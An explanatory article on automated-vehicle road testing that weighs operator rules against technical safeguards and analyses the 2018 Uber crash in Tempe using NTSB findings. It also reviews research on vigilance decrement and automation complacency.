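# Operator supervision and disciplinary rules versus technical safeguards in automated vehicle testing

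## The test operator's job and the two kinds of safeguard

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without continuous human input. Companies that develop these systems usually test them on public roads before the software is finished. During these tests, a trained test operator sits in the driver's seat, watches the system and corrects its mistakes. Other industry names for the job include safety driver, vehicle operator and fallback test driver.

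The arrangement makes the safety of other road users depend on one person's attention, which sometimes lapses. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator at the wheel. A company can guard against lapses by managing the operator, through phone bans, shift limits, training, reminders and dismissal. It can also build safeguards into the vehicle, such as cameras that detect inattention, automatic brakes, and software limits on what the vehicle may attempt. The dispute is over how far rules for operators can replace technical safeguards.

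### Why companies test unfinished systems on public roads

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme of the standards body SAE, puts component tests, simulation and track tests before any driving on public roads in its best practice for test operators (AVSC, 2019).

Developers also test on proving grounds and public roads because a simulation contains only what somebody put into it. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing specialists at nine companies in six countries. These specialists use simulation to run scenarios in bulk and try out hazardous ones, and proving grounds to add real sensors and vehicles. On public roads, the complete system encounters situations and interactions that the simulator may lack. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts, so the interviews describe practice at some companies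 but do not establish how common it is. Waymo, the robotaxi developer, gives a similar account of its own programme in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). It considers simulation, closed-course and road testing all necessary, and reports that road testing provides some of the most direct measures of performance within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design an ADS.

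Measuring an accident rate directly takes a great many miles. Strigini (2021), in slides on assessing automated vehicles, describes the kind of claim a tester would like to make, which is that a given number of accident-free miles provides a given level of confidence that the accident rate is below a target. If the target is one crash per 10 million miles, reaching 95% confidence takes about 30 million crash-free miles, assuming that nobody changes the system along the way. When an operator is on board, those miles include the operator's corrections, so a clean record reflects the performance of the human and the ADS together.

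The public carries some of the risk of testing. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* acknowledges this, since nobody expects the cars or their supervisors to be perfect, and asks how much risk is tolerable. It compares the cars to teenage learners, whom society also allows on the road under adult supervision. The comparison is useful for illustrating consent to risk, but it is weaker as evidence that supervision works, because a learner makes mistakes often enough to keep the adult alert and a good prototype does not.

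### How the job differs from driving

An ordinary driver steers, controls speed, watches the surroundings, plans manoeuvres and responds to events. SAE calls these activities together the dynamic driving task. When the automated driving system (ADS) is on, it performs the entire task and the operator only supervises. The operator becomes a conventional driver again at the takeover, the moment they take manual control from the ADS.

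A customer using driver assistance also supervises the vehicle, so this role is easy to confuse with the test operator's. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), according to the roles the design gives the human and the machine. At levels 1 and 2 the human remains the driver. According to the chart reproduced in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), "You are driving" even with your feet off the pedals. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) belongs in this group. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study with 17 of its users, chose it because it combines a high degree of partial automation with a continuing need for human supervision.

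Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving. At level 3, the human must drive when the feature requests it. At levels 4 and 5, according to the chart from SAE (2021), the features "will not require you to take over driving". A finished level 4 vehicle is designed to operate without a human supervisor. A prototype has an operator only because nobody has yet shown that the design works. The prototype may not signal when the operator needs to intervene.

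Unlike a Tesla customer, the operator is also usually an employee or contractor. The company can select, train, film and dismiss its operators, so it has administrative tools that a carmaker lacks with its customers. Industry guidance also separates the two jobs. SAE's *J3018_202012 Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), which covers prototypes with an ADS, excludes the testing of level 1 and 2 features.

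In driverless operation, no human is available to take over any part of the driving, so a vehicle that cannot safely continue has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb as a test vehicle approaches a crossing, the operator has to watch the road and the system, notice that the ADS is making an error, decide to act, and take control. AVSC groups these steps into two duties, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one, but the four separate steps show more clearly where supervision goes wrong.

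According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the state's revised testing rules, the operator watches the surroundings, the vehicle's responses (steering, braking) and the behaviour of the ADS. Two human weaknesses affect this monitoring. Vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals the longer a person watches for them. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it usually works. AVSC acknowledges that operators have to stay vigilant for longer stretches as the technology improves and errors become rarer.

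To notice a failure, the operator must compare what the vehicle is doing with what it should be doing, and early on the two can look alike. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian keeps going at a steady speed, but so does a car that has detected the pedestrian and will brake a second later. To tell them apart, the operator needs to know when this particular system normally starts to slow.

Operators learn some of what to expect from experience. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a trial in which operators met various safety-critical malfunctions, learned to recognise patterns in them and began taking manual control before an incident could develop. The shuttle's manufacturer refused to release operating data, so the trial provides the operators' observations but no success rate. Operators' knowledge can also go out of date when a software update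 changes how the vehicle behaves. AVSC therefore wants managers to brief crews on every update since their last test.

To decide whether to take over, the operator has to judge whether the ADS will resolve the problem without help. Taking over at every doubt gives the engineers little to study, but waiting reduces the distance available to respond. An operator who takes over then has to use the brake, accelerator and steering wheel correctly and at short notice.

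The operator must succeed at all four steps, so small failure rates compound. Suppose an operator is watching when 95% of errors occur, notices 98% of those errors, decides correctly in 98% of the cases noticed, and carries out 99% of those takeovers properly. Multiplying these figures shows that the operator successfully handles about 90% of errors, despite performing well at every step.

### The hierarchy of controls

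The *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), is a standard way of ranking protective measures in occupational safety. It lists five kinds, from generally most to least effective: elimination of the hazard, substitution of something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

An engineering control uses equipment or design to reduce a hazard or keep it away from people, as a guard on a machine does. In automated vehicles, it is a safeguard built into the vehicle or its software. An administrative control works by changing what people do. NIOSH's examples include training, job rotation and rest breaks; penalties also belong in this group. *The Hierarchy of Controls*, in the magazine Safety+Health, likewise describes engineering controls as isolating people from the hazard and administrative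 controls as changing the way people work.

NIOSH ranks engineering controls above administrative controls because they control exposure "without significant human interaction", whereas administrative controls require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. It says the best engineering controls are part of the original design, need minimal action from the user and prevent users from interfering with them. NIOSH still considers administrative controls potentially effective, and useful while an employer is putting better measures in place.

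The hierarchy exists to protect workers, so it needs some adjustment for road testing, where the person at risk may be a pedestrian who has never heard of the test. Elimination would mean keeping the prototype off public roads. Substitution would mean using a simulator or a track, which can't provide all the evidence that road tests do. That leaves engineering and administrative controls. The test operator is already a safeguard against machine error, and a phone ban is an administrative rule meant to keep the operator attentive. It therefore relies on the operator both to obey the ban and to catch the machine's errors.

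| Safeguard | Kind of control | Where it acts | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone ban | Administrative | Watching | The operator obeys it with nobody looking |
| Training | Administrative | All four steps | The operator recalls it under pressure |
| Second crew member | Administrative | Watching and noticing | The colleague stays alert and speaks up |
| Video review | Administrative | Watching, after the fact | Somebody views the footage and acts on it |
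| Real-time driver monitoring | Engineering, in part | Watching | The operator heeds the warning, unless the vehicle responds itself |
| Automatic emergency braking | Engineering | After the operator has missed an error | Nobody switches it off |
| Manoeuvre limits in software | Engineering | Before an error arises | Engineers choose sensible limits and keep them |

A second crew member provides backup but is still a person following a procedure. AVSC recommends at least two people on board in early testing, so that the operator can concentrate on safety. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs* describes British practice in which the safety driver and the test assistant both continually monitor the surroundings and the digital displays. This gives two chances to notice an error, provided neither person relaxes because the other is there.

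Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without human input when it predicts a collision. SAE does not count it as driving automation, because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. A limit on manoeuvres can be either an administrative or an engineering control, depending on whether the operator or the software enforces it. It is administrative if operators are told at the morning briefing to take over before every left turn across traffic, and an engineering control if the planning software cannot select such a turn.

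### Monitoring on both sides of the line

Driver monitoring uses sensors and software to estimate whether the operator is attentive and awake, and to respond if not. The response determines whether it is an engineering or an administrative safeguard. If a manager samples recordings from a camera in the car the following week, the camera is a disciplinary tool. It may deter phone use if operators believe that someone checks the recordings, but it cannot interrupt a lapse in time to protect a pedestrian. An alarm connected to the same camera can bring the operator's eyes back to the road during the lapse, though the operator still has to react. If the camera can also make the vehicle slow down or stop, the protection no longer depends on the operator's cooperation.

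AVSC accepts either of the weaker versions, real-time alerts or later data review. It says companies should monitor and record their operators and, depending on the system under test, use warnings for alertness, gaze, head position and hands near the wheel. Where a system has no real-time alerts, companies should review trip data periodically. Two companies could therefore both report that they follow the guidance on driver monitoring, even if one has a safeguard that acts in seconds and the other has one that acts after the shift.

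### When the layers multiply, and when they do not

A simple model shows what a backup is worth. For a crash to happen, the ADS must make a dangerous error (E), the operator must miss it (M) and the backup must fail (B). The probability of all three is

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(E) \times P(M \mid E) \times P(B \mid E, M)$$

where the bar means "given that". Only if the three failures are independent, so that one tells you nothing about the others, can a company measure each layer separately and multiply the results.

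In a hypothetical test program, the ADS makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles, the operator misses one in ten of these errors, and AEB fails to prevent one in five of the resulting collisions. If these failures are independent, the crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.2 per mile, or one crash per 500,000 miles. Without AEB, it would be one per 100,000 miles.

It is a strong assumption that safeguards fail independently, and it breaks down first for the operator. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a safety case must be based on how well the operator handles the failures the system actually produces. If engineers halve the system's error rate but the operator, with less to catch, misses twice the proportion of the remaining errors, the crash rate does not change.

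Difficult scenes also make the layers more likely to fail together, because darkness and glare can defeat the ADS, the operator's eyes and the AEB sensors at once. For example, a fifth of the errors might occur in hard conditions, where the operator misses 30% of them and AEB fails 60% of the time. If the figures are 5% and 10% for the other four-fifths, the averages are the same as before, with the operator missing one in ten errors and AEB failing in one in five. But the two now fail together in 4% of errors instead of 2%, which doubles the crash rate to one per 250,000 miles. Strigini makes the general point that the benefit of an automatic safety monitor depends on which hazardous states the main system gets into. Shared equipment can have the same effect, and SAE notes that a driving automation system may share a processing module or operating code with other parts of the vehicle.

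Layered safeguards can still help. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models failures of both perception and driving policy, and finds that simultaneous failures are much less likely than a policy failure after correct detection. The paper presents this as an example of defence in depth, in which one safeguard catches what another misses. The result holds for the modellers' chosen parameters, under which perception failures are rare.

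Management decisions can make both layers fail together without any technical fault. Suppose the company trusts its operators so much that it switches AEB off, perhaps because false alarms disrupt the tests. The backup then fails every time, and the rate rises to one crash per 100,000 miles. The same trust may persuade managers that they can do without the second crew member and the video review. If the operator's miss rate then climbs from 10% to 30%, the company has one crash per 33,000 miles, fifteen times the rate in its original calculation. Neither bench tests of the brakes nor a driving exam for the operator would reveal the problem, because both layers failed as a result of the managers' trust in the operators. By NIOSH's criteria, the braking was a flawed engineering control from the start, since the people it was meant to back up, or their managers, could turn it off.

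## The 2018 Tempe crash: which safeguards were present and which failed

By March 2018, Uber was switching off the factory-fitted automatic emergency braking on its test vehicles whenever the automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and it had cut the crew from two operators to one. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of these vehicles, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was driving, and the operator was looking down until about a second before the impact.

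Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's logs, footage from cameras facing into and out of the cabin, and the operator's phone records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines these records into a timeline accurate to a fraction of a second.

### The drive before the crash

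The operator had worked for Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, since June 2017 and had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times with the ADS on. On the evening of the crash, while the car was parked in Uber's garage, she took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, where the cabin camera could not see it. Her account with a video provider streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive.

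The car spent about 39 minutes on public roads, moving for 31.5 of them and stopped in traffic for the rest. After a brief disengagement, the ADS drove without interruption for the last 19 minutes. While the car was moving, the operator spent nearly 11 minutes (34% of the time) looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first lap that night, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the car would strike Herzberg 23.5 minutes later. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

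The operator's shift began at 7:30 p.m., nearly two and a half hours before the crash. The NTSB found that she had been driving for about 45 minutes of that time, including manual driving inside Uber's terminal. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* instead gives 45 minutes as the time since her shift began. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, so long hours do not explain her lapse.

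### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk, under street lighting.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; classed as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an unknown object, assumed static | Looking down |
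| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, assumed static | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, assumed static | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
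| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; no room left to steer around it; one-second delay begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Off | Brakes |

Until the final fifth of a second before impact, the ADS was slowing the car for a planned right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

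The changing labels mattered because the ADS discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object. Software needs at least two positions to calculate an object's direction, so after each reclassification the ADS relied on a default for the new label until it recorded another position. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Under either default, the ADS did not predict that Herzberg would cross the road.

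The automated driving system (ADS) never classified the victim as a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB links this to the lack of a crosswalk, as does IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Elsewhere the NTSB writes that the ADS could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk. On either reading, Uber had not designed the software to handle jaywalking, a common hazard, although it trained its operators for it. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

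### Braking limits in Uber's software

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the ADS detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. This delay gave the software time to recheck the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over.

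If the danger remained afterwards, the ADS braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. Early coverage, including METRO Magazine's, repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final report shows a narrower restriction, which ruled out hard braking when it could reduce the force of an impact but not prevent it.

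The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. IEEE Spectrum reports that it did, but according to the NTSB the first alert came when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The design therefore depended on the operator seeing the hazard herself before any alert.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of what each limit cost. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and had about 22.3 metres (73 feet) left. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

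$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.3} \approx 8.4\ \text{m/s}^2$$

or 0.85 g. That is above Uber's cap, though below the average of 0.92 g that Tempe police found the car capable of on that road. Suppose the ADS had skipped the delay and started braking at once, within its other limits. Because the braking could only build up slowly, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash (20 m/s³) and the same 0.71 g cap, the impact speed drops to about 23 mph. These figures ignore any lag in the brakes themselves. They suggest that removing the one-second delay would have achieved little unless Uber had also let the brakes come on faster.

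### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking system called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving and switched off automatically when Uber's automated driving system took control. Volvo had enabled Uber to set the car up this way. Both companies told investigators that they did this because City Safety's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to rank competing commands from the two systems.

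These were real engineering problems, but Uber did not replace the protection it removed. City Safety could brake without the operator, even to soften a collision it could not prevent. In the situation it faced on Mill Avenue, Uber's own software could not do this and depended on the operator. The NTSB found that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it displaced.

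Volvo simulated how City Safety would have performed if it had been on. Its engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of the crash. In the model, the system recognised her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the 20 versions, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

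Volvo picked the 20 versions to cover a range of movements, and the published account does not weight them by likelihood, so 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% chance of survival. Volvo also modelled ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Since avoidance depended on her walking clear, the car might still have hit someone who froze or turned back on seeing it. Herzberg looked towards the car about a second before impact.

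The crash was also near the limit of City Safety's capabilities. The system could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and Uber's car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. The system's stated maximum speed reduction for a pedestrian was 28 mph, which is hard to reconcile with simulated impacts below 10 mph. Volvo also had a commercial interest in the simulation results.

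Physical tests provide some independent evidence that automatic emergency braking (AEB) might have helped. Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, slower than Uber's car was going. The NTSB said only that AEB might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, and the evidence supports that wording.

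### The phone ban and the cabin camera

Uber's policy stated that "no driver shall use a hand-held mobile device while driving a test vehicle". The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that trainers went over the rule with the operator in June 2017, and that posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated it. Uber classed any physical use of a phone at the wheel as a critical violation, and the penalty was dismissal. It also required operators to keep their hands over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal.

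Investigators criticised Uber for putting the phone rule in a general booklet instead of a separate document for operators to sign. But the operator had signed an agreement to follow the booklet's rules, so the lack of a separate document is a weak explanation for what she did. Uber's greater weakness was that it seldom checked whether operators followed the rules.

Uber could check whether operators followed its phone rule because a camera in each car recorded them. Managers told investigators that they examined footage at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Uber recorded only the violations it found, so it could not document how often anyone checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, despite the stated penalty.

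The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had earned a performance bonus in the last quarter of 2017. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, or about 16 operators per supervisor, so each supervisor could have watched ten minutes of footage from each of their operators every week in under three hours.

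### From two operators to one

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One sat at the wheel, and an "event tagger" in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. A new dashboard tablet had made the note-taking simpler, and the change let the company run more vehicles.

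The tagger's official job was to keep records, which may be why the role looked dispensable once a tablet could handle most of it. The NTSB also considered the tagger a safeguard, because a second person could spot a hazard and served as a reminder to the operator of her responsibilities. Without a tagger, the operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Removing the second operator also weakened the phone ban. Uber encouraged operators to report one another's violations, and managers usually opened the video because of such a report. An operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report her. In a statement attached to the report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's management as well as to the operator, because the company had dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

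### The probable cause and contributing factors

The board adopted its findings on 19 November 2019, and Insurance Journal reports a 3–0 vote on the probable cause. This was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system". The reason given was that she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The NTSB listed these contributing factors:

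- Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- Uber's "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"
- the impaired pedestrian's crossing of the road outside a crosswalk
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing"

The board attributed all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. It did not include the disabled AEB or the software's braking limits in its causal statement, but listed them among the report's separate findings as decisions that increased the risk of testing on public roads.

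### The dispute over blaming the operator

The human-factors specialist Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. The investigators wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and that the operator's distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. If so, Green argues, she responded as people normally do in her situation, and whoever created that situation caused the crash. Uber had the time, knowledge and money to prevent it, whereas she had a few seconds to act.

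Green suspects that the agency treats the last human act before a crash as its probable cause and anything earlier as a contributing factor. He adds that the agency did not apply this test consistently. Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close to the impact, yet the causal statement lists her crossing as a contributing factor and omits the software.

The main counterargument is that the operator chose to use the phone. The NTSB described the 26.5-second look at it as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". The show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that drive cannot explain the decision to start it, although dozens of uneventful laps may explain why it seemed safe. The NTSB also listed Uber three times among the contributing factors. The agency says it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars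 the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

The operator disputed the account of the phone. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reports that she told investigators she had been monitoring the ADS. She also said she had been using the tablet, but its log shows no input from her in the last 19 minutes. According to Green, she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The phone was out of the cabin camera's view, so no footage shows her watching its screen. The finding that she was rests on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records, which are strong circumstantial evidence.

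Uber could not have known which operator would use a phone on a given night, but its infrequent checks had already caught 18 people doing so. It had good reason to expect more violations and to make sure that one alone would not be enough to kill somebody. Green's objection is therefore persuasive about prevention, even though the NTSB's description of what the operator did is well supported. The agency's recommendations also support the objection, since it addressed them to Uber, regulators and the association of state motor vehicle administrators. Prosecutors, by contrast, said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable and later charged the operator.

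Green is less convincing when he argues that looking away made no difference to the outcome. He points to the dim light, Herzberg's dark clothing and her unexpected approach from the side, and he doubts that an attentive supervisor would have reacted in time. The car was 243 feet away when it left the bend, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. That estimate looks cautious, because stopping from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 70 feet, which leaves 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, to react.

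The visibility evidence is weaker because the police officer who spotted a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet was driving at 5 mph and taking part in a test of whether he could see her. Some attentive operators might have failed to stop. Even so, full braking one second before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to roughly 13 mph, if the brakes took hold at once.

### What Uber changed

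Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One operator | Two, with the passenger-seat operator also watching the road |
| Cabin camera | Recorded footage that managers seldom reviewed | Sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and sends a report to a supervisor |
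| Phone and disciplinary rules | Part of a booklet | Separate documents that each operator acknowledges |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo warning and AEB | Off while the ADS was driving | On |
| ADS emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking just to soften an impact | No delay; brakes hard even if it can only soften an impact |
| Prediction of movement | Lost an object's track with each new label; did not expect jaywalking | Keeps the track; allows for jaywalking |
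| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

To keep Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) on, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. Solving the two problems that had justified switching AEB off took about nine months, while Uber was not testing on public roads.

Uber also simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software. In the simulation, the ADS identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This shows that the engineers had fixed the known fault. It is weaker evidence of how the software would handle hazards they had not yet met, because they already knew about the crash when they wrote that version.

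The NTSB concluded that restoring AEB reduced the risk of testing. It said more cautiously that the second operator and the new camera begin to address the failures of oversight. It thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. Uber had set up an independent safety department and expected to finish introducing a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks, by 2024. Another developer has since acquired Uber's division, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

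The restart offers little evidence about which change helped most, because Uber made the changes together and resumed testing on a very short route. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the braking delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, and its software has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake hard. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) acknowledged Uber's improvements but said the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests.

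## How attention declines while supervising automation

The NTSB described the Tempe operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. By then, psychologists had spent seventy years studying why people miss rare events on a long watch. Their work suggests that attention fades within a single watch and that people check a machine less as they come to trust it. These two processes call for different remedies.

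### The clock test and the vigilance decrement

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed faint echoes late in a watch. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face one step a second, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. The jumps were easy to see for anyone looking out for them, but observers missed more and more of them over a two-hour session, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Much of the decline came early in the session.

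Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the research that followed. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to separate two explanations for a drop in detections. The observer may have lost sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a target from a non-target, or may have become more reluctant to report one. The standard measure of sensitivity is

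$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

For a test operator, H would be the share of real errors that prompt a takeover, and F the share of doubtful but harmless situations that prompt one. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose a fresh operator catches 90% of errors and takes over needlessly in 5% of harmless situations, so d′ is 2.9. Two hours later, the operator catches only 80% of errors. If needless takeovers have also dropped, to 2%, d′ is still 2.9, and the operator recognises errors as well as before but hesitates to act. If needless takeovers remain at 5%, d′ has fallen to 2.5, and the operator has become worse at recognising errors. A company can correct the hesitation by telling operators to take over sooner and not penalising needless takeovers, but an instruction can't restore a lost ability to recognise errors.

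Time on watch is only one cause of the vigilance decrement. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* also lists dull tasks, poor displays, weakening awareness of the task's goal, sustained high workload, and infrequent events that need a response. Test operators face at least the last of these whenever the ADS works well. Because high workload is also a cause, giving operators more to do could also worsen the decrement.

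McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, focus on underload, which arises when a partly automated car on a monotonous motorway leaves its driver with little to do. Underload can impair drivers quickly. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, point out that drivers have performed poorly after only a few minutes of automation, before fatigue could have built up. Shorter shifts would therefore reduce fatigue but only partly prevent the decline in attention.

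### Automation complacency

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who had no reason to think the clock would deal with the double jumps itself, a test operator has a reason to rely on the ADS because it deals with almost everything. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns people from active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail. When a failure occurs, they may struggle to understand its source and choose the right response. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

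Checking less is partly a reasonable response to experience. If a car has handled the same junction correctly 500 times, the operator will probably find nothing wrong on the 501st check. But the company employs the operator to catch the occasion when something is wrong.

Rest can relieve the vigilance decrement, but it does not reduce an operator's trust in the machine, which may grow over months on the same route. Complacency fits the Tempe operator's case better than fatigue does, because she was early in her drive but had completed the same loop 73 times.

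### Looking away, looking without noticing and falling asleep

Disciplinary rules work best against conduct that people choose, such as picking up a phone. A phone ban with a credible chance of detection can plausibly prevent much of this, but phone use may be a symptom of drowsiness or boredom. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) says that drowsy drivers naturally look for stimulation, which can lead them into distraction. An operator who obeys the ban is still bored and may daydream instead.

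The job also requires operators to glance away from the road at a display that shows what the vehicle has detected. The display helps them anticipate the vehicle's behaviour, but it will not show a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed.

An operator whose mind is elsewhere can also look straight at a hazard without noticing it, or see a pedestrian without registering that the car should have started braking. A rule to stay alert does little to prevent this, because the operator may believe they are complying. Favaro and colleagues note that vigilance can drop well before a person feels or looks sleepy. A gaze camera may miss the lapse too, since it records only where the eyes point.

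A ban on falling asleep does little, because operators rarely choose to sleep at the wheel. Rules can help before an operator gets to that point by requiring rest before a shift, limiting hours and allowing tired operators to stop. However, punishment can make these rules less effective. Waymo's framework includes a regular survey in which operators rate their own sleepiness. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use the answers to measure performance, because operators would then have a reason to exaggerate their alertness.

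### Studies of people supervising vehicles on real roads

Waymo's framework also describes a trial from 2012 and 2013, when the company was still Google's self-driving car project. Employees from outside the development team used a prototype on freeways. The prototype steered and controlled speed within a lane but needed constant supervision. The employees had two hours of training and knew that cameras were recording them, but they still used personal devices and took their hands off the wheel for long periods, and some fell asleep. By the end, every participant had shown clear instances of inattention.

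Incautious behaviour appeared in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes. Favaro and colleagues present this difference as a sign of complacency, but longer sessions also give people more time to do something incautious. If the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45, a constant rate of misbehaviour would by itself raise the share from 11% to 41%. If the long sessions averaged 90 minutes, it would explain almost the whole difference. The trial is therefore good evidence that briefly trained people lapse even when they know they are on camera, but weaker evidence about how fast their attention declines. Waymo also has a stake in the interpretation, since it cites the trial as a reason for abandoning systems that rely on a human driver.

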